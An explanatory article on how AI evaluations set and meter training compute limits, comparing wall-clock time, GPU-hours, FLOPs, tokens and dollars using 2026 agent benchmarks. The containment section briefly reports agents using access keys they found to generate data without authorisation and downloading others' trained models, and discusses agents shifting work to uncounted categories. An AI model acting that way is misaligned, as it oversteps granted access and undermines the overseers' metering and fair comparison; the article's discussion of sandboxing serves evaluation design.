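# Measuring and enforcing training compute limits in AI evaluations

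## What a training compute limit is and where it is used

A training compute limit caps how much computation a person or an AI system may use to produce a machine-learning model. In AI evaluations, it is usually one line in the rules, such as one graphics processor for ten hours or 500 dollars' worth of training services. Evaluators want to measure how good a training method is, or how good an AI system is at finding one. Extra computation can make this hard to judge, because a mediocre method with ten times the hardware may well beat a good one.

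### Operations, rates and hardware

A language model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. A computer multiplies these with a numerical representation of text, which is split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The forward pass sends tokens through the model to get a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and then an update, which changes the parameters in that direction. A training run repeats these steps over millions or billions of tokens.

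Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it is possible to count it. One multiplication or one addition of two floating-point numbers (the computer's format for numbers with a fractional part) is one floating-point operation, and FLOPs are a count of them. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOPs. The backward pass costs twice that. As How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it, every matrix product in the forward pass leads to two products of the same size on the way back, one to find how the weights should change and one to pass the error signal down to the layer below. That gives six FLOPs per parameter per training token, and for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens

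$$\text{training compute} \approx 6ND.$$

Merely running the model costs about two FLOPs per parameter per token. So a model with four billion parameters needs about 24 billion FLOPs for each token it trains on and 8 billion for each token it reads or writes afterwards. (The rule leaves out part of the work in the model's attention layers, which matters for long texts.)

Inference compute is the compute used to run a model. An evaluation in which an AI system trains another model involves at least two kinds. The AI system uses some for its own reasoning, usually on its provider's servers. The model being trained uses some whenever somebody tests it or has it generate data, often on the same chip as the training.

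That chip is a GPU (graphics processing unit), which carries out thousands of operations in parallel. Its maker states a peak rate in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. This differs from FLOPs, the total number of operations, but the notation is inconsistent. Chip makers write the rate as "FLOPS", and *transformer math*, a guide to the resources needed for training from the open research group EleutherAI, gives hardware throughput "in FLOPs", the unit it also uses for the total.

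The H100 is a data-centre GPU used in many of these evaluations. NVIDIA (2024) lists a peak rate of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for the SXM version in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. According to a footnote on the datasheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that sit in the matrices in a fixed pattern, and the rate is half as high without it. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the peak rate to plan with is about 989 teraFLOPS.

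### An agent that trains a model

In the first of the two settings where these limits matter, an agent does the training. An agent is a language model that works through tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding on the next command. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model (one that has learned to continue text but not yet to answer questions), a benchmark to improve it on, internet access, one H100 and ten hours. It supplied no starter code, training data or settings. When the time was up, it scored the model that the agent had submitted. One agent with one H100 for ten hours is a convenient running example, called "the ten-hour run" below.

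Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so at peak rate the H100 could deliver about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. By the $6ND$ rule, that would be enough to train a four-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 billion tokens. Real sessions deliver less because the chip spends part of every run waiting for data, and the agent spends part of the ten hours on things other than training.

A session that Rank and colleagues print in condensed form shows how far delivered compute, the compute that goes into the submitted model, can fall below the limit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, busy or idle) to make a four-billion-parameter model better at writing code. It started a training run that would have needed almost fifteen hours, and the run timed out after five hours and 43 minutes, 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut its data from about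 203,000 examples to 20,000 and trained again. It then spent some time on a missing configuration file, and with 48 minutes left it launched the run whose result it submitted. As far as the printed trace shows, none of the computation in the long run reached the final model, so the delivered compute was a small part of the ten GPU-hours.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container where its commands take effect. The GPUs may be inside the sandbox, as in the ten-hour run, or elsewhere on the network. The harness is the software outside the sandbox that runs the agent, meters its use and applies the limits. A scorer tests the submitted model at the end, ideally on data the agent has never seen. In practice, the loop that drives the agent sometimes runs on the same machine as its experiments, where the agent can access it.

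A limit can act at several places in this arrangement:

- On the session as a whole. In *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of small data-science tasks, the harness applies a hard timeout to the agent's working time, and a run that goes over counts as a timeout even if a submission file exists. Scoring happens afterwards and off the clock.
- On the path to the GPUs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave each agent a virtual machine and an account on a shared cluster. A separate management machine holds the agent loop and the access keys, charges every GPU-hour and every model call to the agent's budget, and stops jobs that break the rules.
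- Inside a training service. The agents of Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, have no GPU at all. They work in a container with ordinary processors and send training jobs to a remote service, which checks the remaining budget before each call, records the cost when the work is complete, and halts a training run in progress once the money has gone.
- After submission. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, accept only source code. The agent has four hours on one GPU to develop it, and the organisers then train the model from scratch with that code, for at most twelve hours. Whatever weights the agent produced along the way do not carry over.

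### Comparing training methods directly

In the other setting, which needs no agent, a researcher trains one model with method A and another with method B, using the same amount of computation for each, and checks which model is better. Nobody is trying to get around the limit, so enforcement is hardly an issue, and the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same amount of computation.

The rerun stage of Chi and colleagues comes close to this. They run a research repository's original code and the agent's rewritten version on the same hardware, with the same twelve-hour budget and the same evaluator. Only the source code differs, so they can attribute a win to the change in the code. That seems right, although the two versions may not use the same amount of compute within that budget. Code that finishes early uses less, and faster code fits more operations into the same hours. Whether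 the second difference is a flaw depends on the question being studied. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the task. In its pre-training exercise, an agent that writes faster low-level code can train a larger model within its twelve hours, and the benchmark counts this as skill.

Equal computation is also the natural test for claims about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ask for a "budget-matched comparator", the gain that the same resources would have produced without the new mechanism, for instance by drawing more samples from the original system and keeping the best. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, they found only four that ran the earlier and later procedures from identical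 starting points at a matched budget.

### Why evaluators set limits

There are three reasons to set a limit, and they do not always lead to the same one.

Papers most readily justify compute limits as a way to make results comparable. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) fixes the evaluation budget so that a measured gain comes from a better algorithm and not from additional compute. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Dodge and others that found model comparisons whose conclusions would change with more or less computation. For the same reason, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and agents equivalent resources in *RE-Bench*.

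A training compute limit also caps what an evaluation spends on GPUs. Rank and colleagues assume $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, so one ten-hour run costs up to about $30, and their full grid of 28 combinations of model and benchmark costs up to about $840. The agents' own model calls add between under $35 and about $910 per run. "Run" here presumably means a pass through the whole grid, since the single session described above cost $4.62 in calls. If so, the limit on GPU time controls only about half of the total cost for the most expensive agent. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives a similar split, with over $300 in model calls and perhaps another $360 in GPU time for a full run of the benchmark.

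The third reason for a limit is containment. Anyone who starts an agent that will run autonomously for several hours with a GPU and a network connection should know how much compute it can use and when it will stop. Rank and colleagues observed agents downloading models that others had already trained, and using access keys they had come across to generate training data without authorisation. They take this as a reason for careful sandboxing.

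Suppose that in the ten-hour run the agent leaves the H100 idle for three hours while it reads papers. The rental bill includes those hours, so a limit meant to control cost should count them, but a limit meant to compare how well agents use their experiments arguably should not. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, counts only the time during which the GPU reports non-zero utilization, and allows 40 hours of it. On its own, this rule would let a session with an idle GPU continue indefinitely, so *TasteVal* also limits elapsed time to 120 hours, and a run ends at whichever limit it reaches first. The compute budget excludes the evaluated model's own tokens, which is sensible for measuring how efficiently a model uses experiments but would be a poor way to control spending.

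Suppose the agent finds a stray access key and uses it to have a stronger model write its training data. Its GPU-hours don't change, but its results are no longer comparable with other agents' because it has used a good deal of outside computation, which someone else is paying for. This is probably the most important case for containment, and lowering the limit from ten hours to five would not prevent it. The evaluator would have to restrict what the sandbox can reach and meter every connection out of it.

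The purposes also differ in how exact the limit has to be. Five minutes of overshoot (use beyond the limit before the harness stops the run) adds about 25 cents to the bill, but it might decide which of two closely matched agents ranks higher. A limit for containment can be far above normal use, as long as the process stops there even if the agent tries to keep it running.

Unlike a training compute limit, a legal compute threshold is an amount of training compute that a developer is free to exceed, but above which a law places duties on the developer.

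### Limits in the benchmarks of 2026

Benchmarks that ask agents to do machine-learning research now almost routinely set some limit on resources. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, draws on 18 existing benchmarks and removes the native time caps and budgets so that the agent alone decides when it is done. Many of those tasks don't involve training, so this is better evidence of a general habit of limiting resources than of how common training limits are.

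Where agents do train models, or improve them in other ways, the allowances vary widely. Two further examples are *RSI-Env* (2026), in which an agent improves a model and its surrounding software over successive rounds, and *Gödel Forest* (2026), a method that searches for better training data.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | Improve a small base model on one benchmark | One H100 | 10 hours |
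| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments that a fixed coding agent carries out | One H100 | 40 hours of GPU-busy time; 120 hours elapsed |
| Chi and colleagues | Rewrite a training algorithm | One B300 | 4 hours, then a rerun of up to 12 hours |
| Zhou and colleagues, training tasks | Build a training system from a minimal codebase | Four GB300s | 12 hours, verification excluded |
| Huang and colleagues, first stage | Turn a base model into an assistant | Up to 16 GPUs at a time on a shared cluster of 64 | 1,000 GPU-hours; $300 of model calls; 144 hours elapsed |
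| Meng and colleagues, main experiments | Improve a model and its harness | Remote services | $500 per benchmark run |
| *RSI-Env* | Improve a model and its harness | 32 A800s for training, 32 for inference | Ten rounds of up to 3 hours |
| *Gödel Forest* | Find better training data | Remote training service | 16 hours; $500 of training |

Smaller set-ups have limits too. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which uses medical prediction tasks, allows twelve hours on a machine with eight processor threads and no GPU. The shortest budget in *TML-Bench* is 240 seconds. *1GC-7RC* (2026) sets a limit on elapsed time for each of its seven tasks and allows one GPU per task. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives the agent five hours per task and, on tasks that need a GPU, sets separate GPU-hour budgets for the agent's experiments and for scoring its submissions. *AIM* (2026) limits both the number of experiments and the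 time, allowing at most 60 executions and 24 hours on model-development tasks. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had to balance budgets for their own tokens, external compute and time.

These rules set limits in hours, GPU-hours, dollars or number of experiments. None sets a limit in FLOPs, although the argument from comparability is about how much computation went into a model.

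## Choosing the unit: time, GPU-hours, operations or money

Benchmarks presumably set their limits in hours because hours are easy to measure. A harness can stop a process after ten hours without tracking what the process is doing. To stop it after 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the harness would have to track the model's size, the number of tokens it has trained on and what else ran on the chip, all of which the agent can change during the run. But two ten-hour runs can put very different amounts of computation into a model, so the choice of unit partly determines what the evaluation measures, for instance whether faster code counts as a better method.

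### Wall-clock time on fixed hardware

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, whether or not the machine is doing anything. A limit on it only makes sense if everyone has the same hardware. The harness can measure it to the second without the agent's cooperation. The limit covers everything the agent does, including failed runs and slow data loading, so there is little dispute about what counts. It also rewards efficient code. An agent that rewrites the training loop to process twice as many tokens per hour can train on twice as much data, which is as real an improvement to whoever pays for the machine as a better learning rule.

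Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small research loop built around a time limit. An agent gets one GPU and one file to edit, which contains the model, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the training loop. The agent changes the file, trains for five minutes, checks how well the model predicts held-out text, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that one industry analyst calls this combination of a single file, a single metric and a fixed time per experiment "the Karpathy Loop".

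In the project's documentation, Karpathy gives two reasons for fixing the time. Experiments stay comparable whatever the agent changes, including model size, and the search finds the best model for the machine it runs on. The drawback, he notes, is that results can't be compared with those from other machines. For a laptop, he recommends less varied text, shorter sequences and a depth setting of perhaps four instead of eight. A change that improves results in a five-minute run on an H100 may well worsen them in a five-minute run on a laptop, because different models work best on the two machines.

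The five minutes exclude start-up and compilation, the step that translates code into instructions for the chip. This seems sensible, since otherwise a change that needs recompiling would lose training time. But under the rule as written, an agent can spend extra minutes compiling to speed up the training without those minutes counting toward the limit.

Machines with the same hardware specification can also run at different speeds. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s, and contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, reran a record of 85.56 seconds and got a slightly slower time, which it attributes to noise and hardware differences. A 1% improvement on that record is less than a second, so whenever an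 agent claimed progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times. The apparent gains of two of the six agents disappeared. Random variation matters less over a ten-hour limit, but a machine that is consistently 2% slower gives its agent 2% less compute however long the run.

Measuring time rewards both faster code and less arithmetic, as two changes that agents made to the speedrun show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote the data loader, the code that feeds text to the GPUs, and saved an estimated 0.4% of the time. The model being trained still did the same arithmetic, so a count of its operations would show no improvement. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers look back over late in training. This saved about 0.6% of the time by reducing the arithmetic, which a full count of operations would also show.

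A time limit also tests how well an agent manages its time, whether or not the evaluator wants it to. When Zhou and colleagues gave eleven agents 12 hours each to further train an existing model, four used only 1.7 to 4.2 hours. Some declared the work done too early, some misread the clock, and some ended the session while training was still running.

Wall-clock time is probably the right unit for comparing agents on identical machines when engineering is part of the skill under test. It is less suitable for comparing learning rules, because a good rule with a slow first implementation will lose to a mediocre rule that somebody has optimized for years.

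### GPU-hours

If an agent can choose how many GPUs to use, a limit on elapsed time alone doesn't limit its compute. GPU-hours account for the number of GPUs, and the software that allocates GPUs on a cluster can record them almost exactly. An agent with a GPU-hour limit, such as the 1,000 that Huang and colleagues allow, can run many experiments side by side or a few long ones.

One GPU running for ten hours and ten GPUs running for one hour both use ten GPU-hours, but they are not equally useful. Ten GPUs return ten results at once, while a single GPU lets the agent learn from each result before it plans the next experiment. METR gave its speedrun agents 32 GPUs and tools for running experiments in parallel. METR had the impression that they waited less between experiments than in earlier versions with eight GPUs, and spent money on their own reasoning about twice as fast.

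A limit on GPU-hours gives an agent a reason to release GPUs it isn't using, while a time limit does not. The human contributors METR interviewed said it was common to experiment on a single H100, or in a cloud notebook, and to move to a full eight-GPU machine only for the final measurements. METR's agents had continuous access to all 32 GPUs, and METR thinks this led them to run many experiments inefficiently.

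A total in GPU-hours doesn't show how heavily the chips were used, because idle hours count in full. Zhou and colleagues plotted GPU activity for one agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, across their six tasks. In pre-training (training a language model from scratch), the agent kept all four GPUs busy most of the time. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, it used them in short bursts. When it was building software to run a coding agent, it barely used its one GPU.

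GPU-hours on different types of chip are also not directly comparable. For their reinforcement-learning task, Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare agents with a published recipe written for eight H200 GPUs. Instead of converting the hours, they adapted the recipe to the four GB300s that the agents had and reran the training under the same 12-hour limit. This takes more work than applying a conversion factor, but it is much safer, because the relative speed of two chips depends on what they are running. GPU-hours are a good unit when all the GPUs are of one type and the agent decides how many it needs.

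### From hours to a maximum number of operations

A limit in hours implies a limit in FLOPs, though usually a loose one. If a run has $G$ GPUs with a peak rate of $P$ FLOP/s each, and lasts $t$ seconds, it cannot execute more than

$$C_{\max} = G \times P \times t.$$

For the ten-hour run on one H100, at 989 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, this is the 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs given earlier. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the agent could raise the maximum to about 7.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in the same GPU time by switching formats. An evaluator who doesn't forbid 8-bit training therefore has to use the higher figure as the ceiling.

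Delivered compute is the ceiling multiplied by two fractions, the share of the time that went into the run behind the submitted model, and the share of the peak rate that the chip reached during it. Suppose the agent spends six of its ten hours on that run and the chip reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak. Then the delivered compute is 3.6 × 10¹⁹ × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and by the $6ND$ rule a four-billion-parameter model gets through about 360 million tokens. (Both fractions are made up for the example.)

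Someone setting a limit in FLOPs can reverse this arithmetic to work out how long to book the machine. An H100 takes seven hours to perform 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 40% of peak and fourteen hours at 20%.

### Twelve hours on four GB300s

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much delivered compute can vary under one time limit. In their pre-training task, each agent had 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs to design and train a language model from scratch. The agent started with a basic codebase and about eight million web documents, had no internet access, and could choose the model's size and design. The score was perplexity on 4,007 documents that the agent never saw. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

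Each agent was a language model running in an existing coding-agent program, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The human baseline was a published recipe, OLMo 2 1B, which Zhou and colleagues ran on the same machine, also for 12 hours. The table gives a range or an upper bound for a run's compute where they report no exact figure.

| Agent | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Perplexity |
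|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 1.15 | 21.6 | 1.18 × 10²⁰ | 12.77 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 1.44 | 16.6 | 1.20 × 10²⁰ | 12.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 1.39 | 17.0 | 1.42 × 10²⁰ | 13.33 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 1.89 | 10.1 | 1.1–1.4 × 10²⁰ | 13.60 |
| Human baseline | 1.49 | 31.4 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 14.17 |
| Kimi K3, Codex | 1.26 | 14.4 | 1.1–1.4 × 10²⁰ | 14.43 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 1.73 | 6.5 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 14.81 |
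| GLM 5.3, Codex | 1.29 | 7.9 | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 16.31 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 0.61 | 14.4 | at most 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 16.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 0.66 | 14.1 | at most 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 17.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 1.12 | 9.6 | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ | 20.67 |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | – | – | – | no model |

The five best agents delivered 1.1 to 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and none of the other valid runs got past 6.7 × 10¹⁹. Most of the gap came from one piece of software engineering. The software that Zhou and colleagues supplied could not compile code for the GB300. Five agents patched it, and their runs sustained 795 to 923 TFLOP/s per GPU. The other five stayed in "eager" mode, where the GPU carries out each operation separately instead of several fused together, and reached 307 to 513. (The eleventh agent, MiniMax M3 in Codex, wrote a malformed command after 53 minutes. The program took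 it for the end of the session and stopped the training before it had saved anything.)

Zhou and colleagues conclude that delivered compute, and not architecture, separates the runs. That fits the gap between the top five and the rest, but it fits less well inside either group. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered the most compute of any agent. It started training earliest, ran its GPUs faster than either Opus model and left only 197 seconds of its budget unused, and it still came third. Zhou and colleagues name three plausible causes:

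- It used AdamW, an older optimizer, where both Opus runs used Muon, a newer one that speedrun contributors invented.
- It never let the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fall below 5% of its peak. Opus 5.5 lowered it to zero by the deadline and Opus 5 to 1% of the peak. Small final updates usually help a model settle.
- It fixed the size of its model before measuring how fast the machine could train one, whereas the two Opus agents measured first.

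Nobody reran the task with only one of these changed, so their separate effects are unknown.

Three of the slower runs performed between 6.1 and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and reached perplexities of 14.81, 16.31 and 20.67. The best of them used Muon and the other two used AdamW. The human baseline used more compute than any agent, about twice as much as Opus 5.5, partly because it trained in an 8-bit format, which none of the agents did. Four agents still beat it. The main result also has a confounder, because an agent that can patch a compiler is probably better at choosing an optimizer too. The safest reading is that slow code held half of the agents back badly, and that the training method determined the ranking among runs with similar compute.

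### FLOPs

If Zhou and colleagues had limited FLOPs instead of hours, they would have run a rather different test. With a limit of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the four GPUs would have run for about four and a half hours at the highest rate any agent reached, and about thirteen and a half hours at the lowest. Both agents would have put the same amount of computation into their models, and patching the compiler would only have led to an earlier finish.

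The main attraction of a FLOP limit is that it doesn't depend on the hardware or on how fast the code runs, so FLOPs seem to be the right unit for claims about a training method itself. A multiplication counts the same on any chip, so a laboratory with old GPUs can compare its results with those of a laboratory with new ones. A researcher with a promising learning rule and clumsy code gets the same allowance as a team of specialists in low-level programming. The result also keeps its meaning when the hardware changes, whereas "best after 12 hours on four GB300s" will mean little once those chips are obsolete.

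The drawback of this independence is that the unit ignores whether a method suits real hardware. Some methods need few operations but leave the chip waiting for data from memory most of the time. A FLOP limit makes those methods look more efficient than they are in practice. It also counts an 8-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, although the chip can do the 8-bit one in half the time. And it doesn't limit how long the run takes or how much it costs. The slowest run in the example above could not have used up its allowance within 12 hours, so an evaluator who limits FLOPs still needs a time limit.

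FLOPs are also harder to measure than hours. The evaluator has to estimate them from the model and its training data or infer them from the hardware, and the figure depends on conventions, such as whether the table that turns tokens into numbers counts towards the model's parameters. These difficulties matter much more when an agent writes its own training code and has a reason to report a low number than when a researcher compares two methods with code they control.

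### Tokens and steps

Training tokens and training steps (a step is one update of the parameters) are the easiest things to count in a training program, and papers on training methods often compare methods at equal tokens or equal steps. If the model and the work per token are the same, equal tokens mean equal compute. Matching tokens also isolates how much a method can learn from a given amount of data, which researchers often care about.

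A token limit doesn't limit compute if the agent can change the model's size. Three runs in the table trained on almost the same number of tokens, between 14.1 and 14.4 billion. One of them, Kimi K3 in Codex, used at least 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train a model with 1.26 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 14.43. The other two each used at most 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train models about half that size and reached perplexities of 16.76 and 17.58. An agent limited only by tokens would therefore benefit from training the biggest model that fits on the machine.

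Steps are a worse unit because a step has no fixed size. Opus 5.5 took 1.4 times as many steps as the human baseline but used about two-thirds as many tokens, since it used about a million tokens per step and the baseline used 2.1 million.

Equal data can hide unequal compute even when the model stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs by reinforcement learning. Their method goes back to a few decision points in each attempt, tries a different action there, and plays the alternative through to the end to see whether the original choice helped. They compared it with a standard method, GRPO, and with one that scores intermediate steps. Each collected 24,000 attempts for training. The replays don't count among the 24,000, but they do need GPUs, so the totals were far apart:

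| Method | Attempts collected | H100-hours | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (GRPO) | 24,000 | 188 | 36.4 |
| Scoring of intermediate steps | 24,000 | 233 | 39.1 |
| Counterfactual replay | 24,000 | 321 | 41.7 |

On these figures alone, the new method's 5.3-point lead could come from its 71% more GPU time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three runs do not have equal compute, and they ran a second comparison that gave the standard method the same wall-clock time on the same hardware. It reached 36.7%, hardly better than before, so the lead remained. The second comparison was needed to show that the choice of unit made little difference to the conclusion in this case.

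A limit in hours creates the opposite mismatch. Zhou and colleagues gave every model from their further-training task the same five-hour stage of reinforcement learning before scoring it. The models received between 88 and 273 updates in that time, because each update takes longer for a model that writes long answers. The best-scoring model, from Opus 5.5, got 97 updates, while the next two got about 200 to 250. It's hard to say whether equal hours or equal updates would have been the fairer comparison. Tokens and steps are reasonable units for comparing data sets or learning rules on one fixed model, as long as researchers also report the GPU-hours.

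### Dollars

Unlike the units discussed so far, money can also account for the agent's own reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' pre-training task, model calls cost $44.70 for Opus 5.5 and $5.07 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither amount is included in the 12 hours or the FLOPs. For comparison, the 48 GPU-hours that each agent occupied would cost $144 even at the $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed for the older H100.

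Dollars also make it possible to compare agents with people. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) points out that such a comparison needs both kinds of spending in one unit, or converted into one. Its proposal for doing this is the expenditure horizon. METR defines it as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on an optimization problem. Agents tend to find some improvements quickly and then run dry, while people keep going at a steadier rate. Below the horizon the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. (If agents stop running dry, the two curves never cross and the measure no longer applies.)

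METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. To estimate the human effort, it interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and together produced a 9.8% speedup. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and corrected these estimates upwards because they were lower than the contributors had reported. Both approaches gave roughly 14 to 16 hours per 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, METR rounded this to $2,500 per 1%.

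For the agents, it started six models from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days, including model calls and GPU time. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when remeasured, so their horizons are zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not tested.

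The comparison counts GPU time for the agents but not for the humans. METR justifies this by noting that the two human contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. That seems fair, because they set 25 records between them, so GPU spending was around $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labour.

The price of labour is a bigger problem. METR recalculated the horizons with other assumptions about what a 1% improvement costs a human:

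| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the two models' ranking reverses at the low end. METR acknowledges this sensitivity and argues that some yardstick is better than none. The agents' spending curves don't depend on the assumption and are arguably the more solid result.

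Simple dollar limits have a milder version of the same weakness, because prices vary. With $30, an agent gets twelve hours on an H100 at $2.50 an hour but only ten at $3. If a benchmark keeps the same dollar limit for two years while prices fall, later agents will get more compute than earlier ones, and some of their apparent progress will come from that. Charging agents according to a fixed, published price list would solve this, but the limit would then no longer equal the actual bill. Money is the natural unit when the agent has to choose between thinking longer and running another experiment, or when the alternative is to pay a person.

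### Matching the unit to the purpose

An evaluator can set the limit in one unit and report use in another. Zhou and colleagues set a time limit for their agents and then estimated how many FLOPs each run had delivered. Without that estimate, readers could not have distinguished slow code from poor training methods. For most evaluations of agents, it is probably best to set the limit in hours or GPU-hours, which a harness can enforce reliably, and to report delivered FLOPs and total cost alongside the scores.

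| Unit | Comparing training methods | Comparing agents | Controlling cost | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Only on identical hardware, and if speed counts as part of the method | Good on identical machines; includes engineering and time management | Good if the number of GPUs is fixed | Good; works without knowing what the agent runs |
| GPU-hours | As for wall-clock time | Good where agents choose how many GPUs to use | Good for a single type of GPU | Caps the use of GPUs; needs a time limit as well |
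| FLOPs | Best; independent of chip and code quality | Leaves out engineering skill; hard to meter | Poor; the same count can take three times as long | Poor; relies on an estimate |
| Tokens or steps | Good for one fixed model with equal work per token | Poor; the agent can enlarge the model | Poor | Poor |
| Dollars | Poor; prices change | Good where agents trade reasoning against experiments, or compete with people | Best | Good for services that charge per use; needs a time limit as well |

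## Deciding which work counts against the limit

A limit of ten GPU-hours or 10¹⁹ FLOPs is incomplete without a rule for which work counts towards it. Changing that rule often changes the total much more than measuring more carefully does. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ to train on that move afterwards. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the work. By comparison, the two usual ways of estimating training compute, from the hardware's running time and from the model's size, differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

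### A narrow boundary and a wide one

Much of the published thinking on which work counts comes from regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers take on extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Act's preamble says this total covers computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, which leaves many cases undecided.

In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that, in doubtful cases, a computation should count if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's practice games count because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. Compute used to make a standard data set that other developers could reuse doesn't count, however large the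 amount.

In practice, it is hard to separate reusable data from work that depends on the state of the model being trained. To teach its model Tülu 405B which answers people prefer, the research institute AllenAI collected answers to a set of prompts from both outside models and Tülu itself. Another strong model graded the answers, and AllenAI then trained Tülu on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Erben and colleagues class the prompts, answers and grades as reusable data, which their rule would exclude from the count. But some of the answers came from Tülu, so one could also argue that they depend on its state.

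The study doesn't represent the position of the Commission, which has published separate guidelines for developers. Conventions also differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of AI models, the AI Act counts this compute and President Biden's executive order did not. Epoch's own estimates leave it out. For phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

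In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a much wider boundary that includes all the work of developing a model, including abandoned runs, evaluations, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, a figure that leaves out the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches. They argue that companies could move much of their work into uncounted categories under such rules.

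They allow two exemptions:

- **Open resources that a developer gets from others for free.** If the developer itself released the resource recently, for instance in the last six months, regulators may still want to count it. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and treat it as free.
- **Work that only reduces risks to society**, such as filtering illegal images out of the training data. If this work counted, developers could save compute by skipping it.

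Their other principles are mostly procedural. Developers may use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, but must justify every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. Cost and compute have separate thresholds because paying people to write data is expensive but uses no compute, while machines can generate data for little money using a lot of compute. Regulators should regularly update the thresholds and accounting standards.

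Like a company near a legal threshold, an agent under a compute limit gains by moving work to wherever nobody counts it. A wide boundary with a short list of exceptions is therefore probably the better default for evaluations of agents. In the EU study, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of work that adds up to less than 20% of the total, because the estimate is about that uncertain. This is reasonable for a legal threshold, where the differences that matter are factors of ten, but it is too loose for the ten-hour run, where it would allow up to two hours of uncounted work.

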